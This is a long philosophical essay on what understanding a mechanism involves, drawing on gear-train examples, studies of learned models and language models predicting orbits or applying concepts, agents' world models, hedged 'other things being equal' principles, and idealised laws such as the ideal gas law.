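Other experiments examine what people look for in an explanation. Woo-kyoung Ahn and others asked people to find the cause of a car accident. The participants mostly asked about possible mechanisms, such as whether the driver was drunk, and seldom asked whether other drivers had had accidents that night. Statistics alone can also leave people unconvinced. Johnson and Ahn mention a study in which duct tape got rid of 85% of warts, compared with 60% for freezing. They expect people to find this result much easier to believe after learning that the tape may irritate the skin and so set off an immune response to the virus.

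Mechanisms may matter more to people's judgements of an explanation than to their judgements of the cause. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, in *Explanations and Causal Judgments are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, gave 492 people tables of made-up data, for example on whether women cyclists were more likely than men to have been hit by a bus at an intersection. Half also read about a possible mechanism: women obey red lights more often, so they wait in the bus driver's blind spot. Participants then used a nine-point scale to rate either how strongly being a woman caused such accidents, how good an explanation it was, or how well they felt they understood the connection.

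The correlation ranged over four levels, from almost none to perfect. Each step up raised the causal ratings by about 1.4 points on average, the explanation ratings by 1.1 and the understanding ratings by only 0.8. The mechanism raised all three by similar amounts. In a later experiment, with 251 people and less emphasis on the tables, the mechanism raised the explanation ratings by about 1.0, the understanding ratings by 0.9 and the causal ratings by only 0.4. The increase for understanding wasn't reliably different from either of the other two. In a final experiment with 91 people, the mechanism again made more difference to the explanation ratings than to the causal ratings, but that experiment didn't include the question about understanding.

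These results count against any simple view on which people feel they understand a connection exactly to the extent that they believe one thing causes the other. The best version of the propositional account is unaffected, because it also requires truths about the steps in between. A couple of sentences about red lights and blind spots made people feel that they understood better. But they may have been using an ability they already had, since most adults know what a blind spot is and can easily follow the story from the red light to the collision, so the result doesn't show that learning a few claims is enough. The researchers also presented the mechanism only as a hypothesis, so the participants gained a sense of understanding without learning whether the mechanism was real.

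People can feel that they understand something even when they have received no explanation of it. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* reports four experiments on unfamiliar natural phenomena, none of which were explained to the participants. People rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists understood the phenomenon than if they read that scientists did not yet understand it. This happened only when the scientists' explanation was supposedly available to the participants, not when the scientists were keeping it secret. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may similarly believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

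On both accounts, these people understood the phenomenon no better than before, since they had learnt no truths about how it works and no way of deriving anything. So people's ratings of their own understanding are poor evidence about what understanding is. Ratings of other people's understanding may be more useful, because the raters can see what the other person knows and how she came to know it. In the study about Becky and the chestnut, for instance, luck made hardly any difference to how people rated her knowledge or her understanding.

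A more direct test would be to describe Nora and Piet to people and ask which of them understands the gears. If most people chose Piet, that would be some evidence that the ordinary notion of understanding is closer to mastery. But they might choose him only because Nora's list is short. If the experimenters made it longer, many participants would probably assume she could work out the answers herself.

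## Does a learned model that predicts a mechanism's results understand it?

An engineer can predict what gear trains will do without Nora's list or Piet's method. She can record how many trains behave and have a computer fit a formula to the records by adjusting the numbers in it, called weights. The result is a *learned model*, a predictor whose inner workings come from training on data rather than from a person who wrote them. We can ask whether the model understands gear trains, and whether the engineer does now that she can get a right answer from it whenever she likes. The answers can differ, though people often treat the two questions as one. For example, Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's tables of observations to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse, but the tables themselves did not understand the planets.

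### A predictor fitted to three gears

Suppose all the engineer's records come from rows of three gears, and the formula has a single weight, w:

turns of the last gear = w × (T₁/T₃) × turns of the first gear

After training, w is 1. The model then gives the right answer for every row of three gears, including rows with tooth counts absent from the records, so it isn't a lookup table.

Now she puts a fourth gear between the second and the last. The formula has no variable for it, so for the gears in the original example the model still predicts two thirds of a turn clockwise, which is now the wrong direction. The general rule for *n* gears includes a factor for direction, (−1)ⁿ⁻¹, which is always 1 when there are three gears. No number of three-gear records could have distinguished this factor from the number 1.

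She could add rows of four gears and let w depend on *n*. Then w must be 1 for three gears and −1 for four. If the model fits a straight line, it gets w = 7 − 2n, which matches all the records. For five gears this gives −3, so the model predicts that the last gear will turn three times as far as it should, and in the wrong direction. A model that fits a suitable wave instead would get every row right. Both models fit the records equally well, but they differ in how they tend to generalise beyond them. Machine-learning researchers call this tendency *inductive bias*.

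On the propositional account, we have to decide whether a weight can hold a conditional. If a model holds a conditional whenever it would give the right output for that condition, then a slide rule holds conditionals too. On a stricter view, something inside the model must stand for the condition, and the output must depend on it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes evidence of this kind from a neural network, a learned model made of many layers of simple units. Li and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read off what was on over 98% of the squares from the network's internal activity. When they altered this activity so that it stood for a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

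The engineer's formula passes even the stricter test for some conditionals, since T₁ and T₃ stand for tooth counts and the output depends on them. But the best version of the propositional account also requires general conditionals about the parts, and the formula doesn't describe how one gear affects the next.

On the mastery account, the question is whether running a fitted predictor counts as using a method one has mastered. It is a repeatable way of getting from conditions to results. The objection that a formula is a method, not something that has mastered one, is weaker against a computer that carries out the whole procedure without help. The clearer problem is that the procedure skips the mechanism's own steps and goes straight from the first gear to the last, like the pupil who has memorised the formula for a row. On the best version of either account, therefore, this model doesn't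 understand gear trains.

### What is inside the box

In *Gears vs Behavior*, John Wentworth imagines a box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, and a competition to predict the wheel's motion from the crank's. The winning model is extremely accurate, but it doesn't represent the gears inside the box, and it would make the same predictions whether there were three gears or five. A "gears-level" model also predicts what someone will find on opening the box, so it could be wrong even if it predicted every turn of the wheel correctly.

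The difference matters most when something changes. If someone attaches a motor to the crank, the box will run at speeds for which there are no data. The box may also have a switch that disconnects the gears. If nobody has ever used the switch, records of the box's past behaviour can't show what it does, but a person who looks inside can see it at once.

Wentworth's real-world example is an economy. Almost a century of data showed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. Some people concluded that governments could keep unemployment low by creating permanent inflation. In the 1970s, both were high for several years. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had modelled how individuals form expectations and make decisions, and so had predicted that the relationship would break down once people expected the inflation. In Woodward's terms, the data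 supported a correlation but not a conditional about what would happen if a central bank intervened.

A gears-level model can be false, so having one isn't enough for understanding. Someone who thinks a three-gear box contains five gears has a gears-level model of it. The test also doesn't rule out learned models in general. An engineer could train a model on photographs of open boxes and records of their behaviour, and it might then predict what is inside a new box quite well. The problem with the three-gear predictor is therefore the data and formula she chose, not that she trained it.

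### The person who uses the model

The engineer is in much the same position as Nora, except that the engineer can use her source to answer more questions. The formula leaves out the middle gear, so she can see that the gear makes no difference, but she can't see why.

Emily Sullivan, who argued that understanding needs no special know-how, also argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to understanding the world with large neural networks is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models. She considers this a bigger obstacle than opacity, the common worry among philosophers that the networks' workings are too complex for anyone to follow. One of her examples is a network that detects skin cancer from photographs. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand the disease even if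 they can't follow its calculations. There is no such evidence to support a network that researchers trained to guess people's sexual orientation from their faces.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding but reject it for explanatory understanding. They argue that to understand why something happens, a person has to grasp the explanation, and she can't do that if it is hidden in a model that nobody understands.

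The gear predictor suggests that they are right about explanatory understanding. Its formula fits on one line, so it isn't opaque, and there is very strong evidence that it gives correct results for three gears. The engineer still doesn't understand why the last gear turns clockwise. Sullivan could answer that the evidence has to support both the model's outputs and the way it connects causes and effects. That seems fair, but to check it the engineer would have to know what connections the model contains, and opacity makes that difficult in a large network.

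Users can also bring their own knowledge. Wentworth describes how the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times in the nineteenth century and found that they were slightly unfair. The frequencies alone don't show a die's shape, but in 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes combined them with knowledge of how people make dice. He reasoned that the last cut is the hardest to get even, and that the hollowed-out pips leave slightly less mass near some faces than others. He concluded that one die was slightly shorter between the 3 and 4 faces than in the other two directions.

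In a footnote to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) credit Sullivan with the view that how much people can understand *with* a language model depends on how much understanding there is *in* it. This would be too strong as a general rule for learned models, because Jaynes got an explanation out of a list of dice rolls, which contained no understanding.

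### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits, but he couldn't explain the shape. Newton explained it by a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

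They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next, using simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. The model had 109 million weights. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

They then trained the same network a little further to predict the *force* on a planet. If it had already learnt something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. But when they supplied 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. They repeated the exercise with about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the network's predictions followed. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all wrong. In one, the force depended on one of the masses but not on the distance.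 When they instead gave the program predictions from a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

This is good evidence that the network had no single law of gravity to apply to a new task. It is weaker evidence about how the network predicted orbits, because the further training may not draw on everything the network has learnt. The same study's results for Othello illustrate this difficulty. Vafa and colleagues measured how far a network treats different sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one. But when both were then trained to judge which player had more discs, the one trained on games got 95.6% right and the other 75.4%, so the games had evidently taught it something useful about the board.

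In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, which made distances hard to learn. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

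Newton's law makes two positions enough. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units that make its acceleration 1 towards the sun. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the next position is

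(2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0 + 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199)

This is correct to three decimal places. Kepler's method would be to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue along the curve.

The researchers found signs of both methods. When the network could use only two positions, they could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). When it could use 100, they could read the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (0.9). The network also made better predictions with 100 positions, because noise has less effect on a curve fitted to many points.

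So the network that seems to follow the mechanism more closely predicts less accurately. A planet's position a hundred steps ago doesn't affect the force on it now, and only the short-memory network has to predict without it. Judging understanding by accuracy would therefore rank the two networks the wrong way round. However, Liu and colleagues used the same solar mass throughout, so they didn't test whether either network had learnt how gravity depends on mass. Being able to read off the force from the network also doesn't prove that the network uses it, and they didn't run a test like the one in which Li and colleagues altered the Othello board.

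### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Language models have the opposite problem. Their training texts contain Newton's law many times, but they can fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise this themselves. Across five solar systems, most of the answers were poor. Strevens's physics student has much the same trouble, since she knows the law but can't tell where it applies.

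*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models for this pattern, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example and 40% of those that asked it to edit one. It also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, where guessing would have got half of them wrong. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that didn't fit it, and then agreed that the line didn't rhyme.

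The researchers argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. A language model may go wrong in ways no exam writer has anticipated, so a good exam result is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. But the researchers go too far when they suggest that anyone who can define a concept can use it, since Strevens's biology student might be able to define a concept but not use it. In response to the worry that people might fail the same tasks, they gave examples of the models' mistakes but did not test people.

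Much stronger models have since replaced those seven, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Later studies suggest that the gap varies. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story believes or knows with how well they apply this, for instance to predict what the character will do. On one set of questions, a Llama model scored 99.4% for recognition and 27.5% for application. On another set, the gap ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, and in one comparison a Qwen model did better at application. The Llama model's gap therefore doesn't reflect a general inability of language models to apply what they can state.

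A different kind of test requires a model to follow a mechanism's steps and then say what caused the result. In *TempoBench* (2025), every leading model tested got between 75.3% and 96.0% of the steps right when it only had to work out what a system would do. The models did worse at identifying causes. Those that answered without extended reasoning named about 94% of the real causes, but only about 48% of the conditions they named were causes. Someone could make the same kind of mistake by tracing a gear train correctly and then wrongly citing the middle gear's tooth count as a reason why the last gear makes two thirds of a turn. Extended reasoning raised the share of named conditions that were causes to about 65%, but the models then missed nearly half of the real causes.

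These results are a problem for any mastery account that requires only the ability to carry out the steps. On Dellsén's view, by contrast, understanding includes knowing what does *not* depend on what, which the models often got wrong.

### Can one have the ability without the conditionals?

The learned models discussed so far only answer questions. Jonathan Richens and colleagues study systems that act. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), they prove that one can work out conditionals about the world from a sufficiently capable agent's choices.

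The agent lives in an environment with a limited number of states, which it can observe. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps, and for every one of these goals it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ is the proportion by which it may fall short. The theorem states that the agent's policy, meaning its choice of action for every goal and situation, then determines all the probabilities in the environment to within a certain error. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the goals get longer.

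The proof works by making the agent choose between bets. Suppose that pulling a worn lever engages a gear 70% of the time, and that the agent is going to pull it 100 times. It must first bet either that the gear will engage more than *k* times or that it will engage *k* times or fewer. A good agent chooses the first bet when *k* is small and the second when *k* is large. A perfect agent switches at about *k* = 70, so an observer who sees only its choices can conclude that the probability is about 0.7.

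An imperfect agent with δ = 0.5 may pick the less likely outcome as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. With 100 pulls, it might therefore switch about two pulls too early or too late, which changes the observer's estimate by 0.02. With 10,000 pulls, it might switch about 20 pulls too early or too late, but the error is only 0.002. A hundred times as many pulls make the estimate ten times as accurate, consistent with the 1/√n rule.

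The probabilities amount to conditionals of the form "if the agent did this in that state, such-and-such would follow with probability 0.7". So if an agent has this very broad ability, its behaviour determines the conditionals. This somewhat supports the suspicion that the two accounts of understanding usually apply to the same individuals. It doesn't show that the agent *knows* the conditionals, because the observer is the one who works them out. Freeborn makes a similar point about neural networks. If investigators extract information from a system with tools that the system doesn't use, they have shown that the information is there, but not that the system can derive anything from it.

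The conditionals also concern only the states the agent can observe. If those states are the positions of a crank and a wheel, the agent would make the same choices for Wentworth's three-gear and five-gear boxes, so nobody could tell from its choices what was inside.

Few real agents are good at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that failed completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the goals got longer, this error fell at about the same rate. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) handles uneven ability by considering one transition at a time. If an agent reliably achieves goals built around a particular transition, one can estimate that transition's probability, even if the agent is poor at other things. For example, an agent that is good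 with the crank may let us learn a lot about how the crank works without revealing anything about the switch.

### Understanding in pieces

Freeborn proposes an account of understanding that could apply to machines. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property rather than merely memorising data, stable rules connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive the property. Running a trained network counts as deriving, as long as the system itself translates situations into inputs for the network and translates the network's outputs into claims.

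The three-gear predictor meets all these conditions for the turns of the last gear. So would a network that calculated the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, which suggests that the account doesn't capture understanding *why*. Freeborn calls his account deliberately thin and leaves causal understanding to others. The account is more useful for describing what kind of grasp a model has of its subject.

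Freeborn trained two models on 12 of Brahe's observations of Mars, along with some related measurements. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky on each date. He built an elliptical orbit with adjustable dimensions into the other. The second model gave a Martian year of 687.05 days, which is almost exactly right, and an eccentricity (how far the ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, where the modern figure is 0.093. But Freeborn admits that he had given it most of Kepler's insight in advance, so he deserves at least some of the credit.

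He suspects that most neural networks have a "fractured" understanding. They pick up real regularities, but in many local pieces that don't support one another. An engineer would understand gears in a similar way if she trained one formula for rows of three, another for rows of four, and so on. Each formula would be correct, but evidence for one would give her no reason to trust the next. If she noticed that the sign alternates with each added gear, she could replace them all with a single rule.

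Beckmann and Queloz also think one network can contain several kinds of mechanism, and distinguish three sorts of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding when it connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects such concepts into facts and tracks changes. *Principled* understanding replaces many memorised facts with one compact procedure that produces them all, as happens in small networks that learn modular addition.

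Their approach suggests assessing a model's understanding task by task. It could also explain why a language model defines a rhyme scheme correctly and then breaks it when writing a poem, if different mechanisms produce the definition and the poem. But a compact procedure need not explain anything, which is also a limitation of Wilkenfeld's account.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Michael Stuart denies that any current algorithm has the sort of understanding that consists in being able to do things. He holds that such understanding requires skills, which people learn by deliberate practice and deserve credit for. A radiologist's eye for tumours is a skill, while naturally good eyesight is only an ability. Algorithms, he says, aren't aware of what they are doing and don't control it, so they can't be responsible for their abilities, though people can use them to build skills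 of their own. He opposes Barman and colleagues' proposal to credit a person or a machine with understanding to the extent that it represents a phenomenon, explains it correctly and draws a broad range of correct counterfactual inferences.

Stuart relies on what he takes to be the majority view, that algorithms lack responsibility, and doesn't argue for it at length. But even if he is right, responsibility seems to bear more on whether someone deserves praise for understanding than on whether they understand. He allows that a person can understand a simple traffic sign without having done anything praiseworthy. Suppose a network could trace the motion through any arrangement of gears, identify when two of them share an axle, and say correctly which features of the train made no difference. It might deserve no credit for this, but it is hard to say what it would fail to understand about the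 gears.

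## Can vague principles give understanding of a mechanism?

The rule for a row of gears gives one definite answer for every row. People rarely have a rule this exact for an economy or a family. They rely on *hedged principles*, generalisations that hold only roughly or "other things being equal", such as "printing money causes inflation" or "free prices move goods to where they are wanted". A government that prints money to pay its debts usually raises inflation, but not if people hoard the new notes instead of spending them.

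Both accounts have trouble with vague principles. The propositional account requires true claims, and "printing money always causes inflation" is false. Adding "other things being equal" might only turn it into "printing money causes inflation, except when it doesn't", which is uninformative. The mastery account requires a method for deriving results. Someone can trace where the new money goes, but whether prices rise depends on how much of it people spend. If his method doesn't determine how much they spend, he can reach either answer, and no outcome would show that he had made a mistake.

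The gear train has this problem too, to some degree. Nora's conditional about the third gear making two thirds of a turn is false if a tooth breaks or a gear slips on its axle. Nobody could easily list everything that might go wrong, so the conditionals on Nora's list include an unstated hedge that nothing does. If an unstated hedge made a claim empty, those conditionals would be empty too.

### What "other things being equal" refers to

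The philosophers' Latin for "other things being equal" is *ceteris paribus*. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, points out that a mechanism may fail to start because something it needs is missing, that something outside may interfere with it, and that something may later undo its effect. (Dogs have four legs, but some have had an amputation.) One could take the hedge to weaken "all" to "most", or just to warn that there are exceptions. Strevens thinks it limits the claim to cases in which one particular mechanism works properly. On his proposal, "other things being equal, in conditions Z, Fs are G" means roughly:

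If O holds, then Z and F together produce G through mechanism M.

O covers whatever else M needs to work. *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation* (Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, 2018) gives the example that, other things being equal, pressing the lever flushes the toilet. M is the mechanism in the cistern, F is pressing the lever, Z is the cistern being full, and G is the flush. O rules out a snapped chain and many other faults the user has never thought of.

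According to Strevens, the speaker needn't know what O contains. Suppose biologists find a population of grey ravens and conclude that "ravens are black" is false. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had stopped the birds from developing black feathers. Strevens thinks they would then decide that the grey ravens had never been counterexamples, because the claim was about ravens' natural colouring. On this view, the claim had always included a condition about the pollutant, even before anyone had heard of it.

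A hedged claim can still be exact about what happens. Henrietta Leavitt noticed that certain stars that brighten and fade, now called Cepheids, are brighter the longer their cycle lasts. Strevens gives the relation as

M = −2.81 log P − 1.43

where M is now the star's absolute magnitude (lower numbers mean brighter stars) and P is the length of the cycle in days. A 10-day star has a magnitude of −4.24 and a 100-day star −7.05, which makes the second about 13 times as bright. Leavitt didn't know why these stars vary, but she could intend her claim to cover whatever mechanism made the ones she had studied vary. When astronomers later found variable stars that didn't fit such a formula, and learnt that a different mechanism was at work in them, they classed them as a new kind of star.

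Hedged claims can also be false. The hedged claim that ravens are black would be false if ravens were naturally grey and a rare illness had blackened the first ones people saw. The Phillips curve is a harder case. It broke down once people came to expect inflation, but it holds as long as those expectations stay constant, so a hedge might seem to make it true. Strevens replies that economists meant the mechanisms actually driving the post-war economies, in which expectations could easily change, and that their claim about those mechanisms was false. This reply depends on economists having meant something fairly definite, but an economist in 1960 who had never thought about expectations might not have been able to say which mechanism he meant.

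Some hedged claims have no mechanism behind them. Victorian doctors diagnosed "hysteria" in women with many unrelated complaints. Strevens says that "hysteria causes insomnia" is neither true nor false, because there is nothing for its hedge to refer to.

If Strevens is right, the propositional account can count hedged principles among the truths a person knows, but knowing them adds little to her understanding. Strevens himself says that scientists don't comprehend much of the content of their own hypotheses. Leavitt's claim was true because of a mechanism she knew nothing about. She could refer to that mechanism without knowing how it worked, a little like the boy who knows that something called "faulty wiring" burnt the house down.

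### Using a principle without seeing how it works

Cartwright and colleagues agree that the hedge refers to a mechanism, but ask how people can use a claim when they can't tell whether its conditions hold. They also cite the philosopher Julian Reiss's warning that unless we can pick out a particular mechanism, the claim amounts only to "there is some mechanism which, if it were present, would make Fs cause Gs", which is true of almost anything.

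Their answer is that people learn *markers*, which show that the right sort of system is present, and *cautions*, which concern what damages it. A gardener can tell an acorn from a nasturtium seed, and knows not to plant acorns that still float after a day in water, without knowing how either seed grows. Markers can guide policy too. Some governments pay poor families to send their children to school and have them vaccinated. An official choosing where to do this can look for places where parents want the money and don't much mind their children being educated, schools and clinics are near enough and well enough staffed, and the government cares about families' welfare.

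Markers and cautions are conditionals, and the gardener may know hundreds of them, but hers are about when a seed will grow, not what happens inside it. Neither the mastery account nor the best version of the propositional account would credit her with understanding how an acorn becomes an oak. The official has a better claim to understanding, because his markers correspond to steps by which the payments work. If the clinic has no nurses, he can work out that vaccinations won't rise however much the parents want the money.

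Cartwright and colleagues also say that to explain why a hedged principle holds, one has to derive it from the arrangement of the parts together with general laws that apply elsewhere too. This is close to Hempel's view of explanation, which many writers on mechanisms reject. For example, in Robert Millikan's experiment to measure the charge of the electron, a charged oil drop hangs still between two metal plates because the electric force on it balances its weight. The same law of electric attraction and repulsion helps explain how a signal travels along a nerve cell, where the parts are arranged quite differently.

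Many of these general laws describe only what one cause contributes. Gravity pulls the oil drop down even though the drop doesn't fall. Likewise, "printing money pushes prices up" might be true when prices stay flat, if something else is pushing them down. That reading makes sense only if one can say, at least roughly, what the other influences are and how they combine, because otherwise any outcome would fit the law.

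### Explaining after the fact

The social theorist Jon Elster thinks social scientists often can't say how the influences combine but can explain things anyway. In *A plea for mechanisms*, Elster (1998) places mechanisms between general laws and mere descriptions. He defines a mechanism, roughly, as a common and recognisable causal pattern that people can't use for prediction because they don't know what triggers it or what its overall effect will be. This is a special sense of the word, and in later work Elster calls the steps from a cause to its effect a "causal chain".

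Elster's examples often come in opposite pairs. Some children of alcoholics become alcoholics, and others never drink. One mechanism is doing what your parents do, and the other is doing the opposite. Nobody can tell in advance which a child will do, but if she grows up to be a teetotaller, he says, we may suspect we know why.

The pair of mechanisms fits the teetotaller and the alcoholic equally well, so her not drinking is weak evidence that she was reacting against her parents. She may just dislike the taste. The evidence would be stronger if she had also rejected their religion and politics, or had started to drink and stopped after seeing her father drunk. The explanation would then have some support besides the fact it was meant to explain.

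In another of Elster's cases, both mechanisms operate at once. Training makes people better swimmers, which protects them, but it also makes them more confident, so they take more risks. Suppose an untrained swimmer goes into open water 10 times a year, with a 2 in 100,000 chance of drowning each time. Training halves the danger of each swim. If she now goes 15 times a year, her yearly risk falls from about 20 in 100,000 to 15. If she goes 30 times, it rises to 30. Someone who knows only that the two effects are opposed can't say which will be larger, but he knows he would need to measure how much safer each swim becomes and how many more swims she takes. He couldn't learn that from the proverb "the best swimmers drown" alone.

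Persson (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation in social contexts*, finds a paradox in Elster's scheme. Suppose we learn that men who have once swum two kilometres in an indoor pool badly overestimate what they can do in a cold lake, and that this determines the outcome for them. Because the outcome is no longer uncertain, we no longer have a mechanism in Elster's sense, but we don't have a general law either, since the finding may hold only for these men. The scheme then implies that we could explain their deaths before we learnt this but can't now. Persson rightly rejects this conclusion, because learning more about the causes normally improves an explanation.

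Persson's other example is a 1982 study, which found that a model in which money supply growth drives inflation worked for Sri Lanka but failed badly for South Korea. An economist who learns why the model works in Sri Lanka understands Sri Lankan inflation better, even if she can't apply what she has learnt anywhere else. Both accounts allow this, since neither requires the conditionals or the method to hold for every country. Being able to explain but not predict seems to be a stage of partial understanding rather than a special kind of understanding.

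### The invisible hand

Adam Smith's phrase "the invisible hand" now stands for the idea that people who buy and sell for their own ends can get goods to where others want them without anyone planning it. Wilkenfeld uses it as an example of a small kernel from which people can work out a great deal. He points out that a school textbook can contain most of the important results of *The Wealth of Nations*, and that some readers work out much more from them than others do. Smith himself saw that his principles would lead to the problem of monopolies, which many politicians who praise the invisible hand overlook.

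How much can someone derive from it? Take Wilkenfeld's hurricane on the Gulf Coast. If it stops the oil platforms, there is less oil for sale at the old price. Buyers compete for what is left, so the price rises, and then some of them use less while producers elsewhere pump more. This gives a direction, as in de Regt's test of seeing a theory's consequences without exact calculation, but it doesn't give an amount. Suppose the storm cuts supply by 2%, and each 1% rise in price makes buyers purchase 0.1% less and other producers sell 0.1% more. Each 1% rise then closes 0.2 points of the gap, so the price has to rise by about

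2 ÷ 0.2 = 10%

If both responses were four times as strong, the rise would be only 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5%. Nobody can work out these figures from the principle alone.

Even the direction of the price change depends on how the industry is arranged. The Gulf Coast also has refineries, which buy crude oil and turn it into petrol. If the hurricane shuts down the refineries but spares the platforms, there is as much crude as before but fewer buyers, so crude gets cheaper while petrol gets more expensive. Someone who can trace who is buying from whom will predict this using the same principle, while someone who has only learnt that hurricanes raise oil prices will get it wrong.

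It also helps to know how prices have their effect. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, describes the price system as a way of communicating information. According to *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, a price both conveys how scarce something is and gives people a motive to respond. A driver in Ohio who sees that petrol has become more expensive puts off a trip, even if she hasn't heard of the hurricane that caused the increase. This version also shows that "where they are wanted" is vague. People's wants affect the price only if they can pay, so during a famine merchants may ship grain away from a region where people are starving but have no money, whereas someone who knew only the slogan might expect the opposite.

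On the propositional account, a person who knows only the slogan knows one hedged truth at best, while the person who can handle the refineries knows many more, about buyers, sellers and what each would do at a different price. On the mastery account, the first person has no method, while the second can follow each purchase, even in markets they have never considered. The second person understands more on both accounts, but the mastery account more easily explains why one reader of the same few textbook sentences learns only a slogan and another can foresee monopolies. The rougher method also answers the worry about checking, because it gives definite results that could turn out to be wrong, such as "crude will get cheaper".

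### Principles that are false

Some principles are exact and useful but, strictly speaking, false. The ideal gas law is

PV = nRT

where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant. It treats molecules as though they took up no space and didn't attract one another. For one standard unit (a mole) of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 24.9-litre container, it gives a pressure of 1 bar, about that of the atmosphere. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of the molecules, gives a figure less than half a percent lower. If we squeeze the gas into a hundredth of the space, the ideal law gives 100 bar and the van der Waals equation only about 62.

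Does a person who relies on such a law understand gases? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Zagzebski's view that understanding doesn't always require true beliefs, and that the truth may even hinder it. For example, an object falling in a vacuum near the ground speeds up by about 32 feet per second every second. This rule ignores the pull of everything except the earth, but Zagzebski thinks that for most purposes people understand more by believing it than by struggling with the much more complicated truth.

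Elgin goes further in *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), arguing that requiring truth fits neither science nor how we normally talk about understanding. Copernicus held that the earth travels round the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers no longer say that the earth simply moves round the sun, because all motion is relative. Elgin says that each step improved our understanding, though a central claim of Copernicus's theory was false. Likewise, a seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes has grasped something about evolution, even if the common ancestor was not strictly an ape.

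Opponents of this view have some good objections. If truth didn't matter at all, a coherent hallucination could give someone understanding of real events, and two people who disagreed about everything could understand a subject equally well. It would also be odd for a student with a bad grade to say, as students do, "I thought I understood this, but I didn't." These objections work better against a view that requires only coherence than against Elgin's. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin requires that a person's commitments be "grounded in fact" and respond to evidence, which rules out the hallucination.

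Pritchard replies to Elgin that scientists use the ideal gas law as a helpful fiction without believing it, and that a scientist who thought it was literally true would understand gases less well than her colleagues. Lewis Ross's *The truth about better understanding?* also argues that a view on which understanding strictly requires truth can deal with both false theories and idealisations.

In Copernicus's case, the defenders of truth can point to the conditionals he got right. He could explain that Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky because the earth is overtaking it, and he was right that this would not happen in the same way if the earth stood still. The earth's real distance from the sun varies by less than 2% either side of its average, so his mistaken belief that the orbit was a circle makes few of his answers to such questions wrong. By the test of centrality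 suggested earlier, that belief was less central than it looks. The seven-year-old is also right about most of what follows from our having ape-like ancestors.

Idealisations are a harder case, because scientists keep using them even after they know they are inaccurate. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that scientists *ought* to leave some details out, since too much information hides the patterns that matter. *Non-factive Understanding* (2019) also concludes that the ideal gas law supports the view that an account can depart far from the truth and still give understanding. Establishing this view requires showing that a false claim helps, and that neither replacing it with a more accurate one nor giving it up would bring better understanding.

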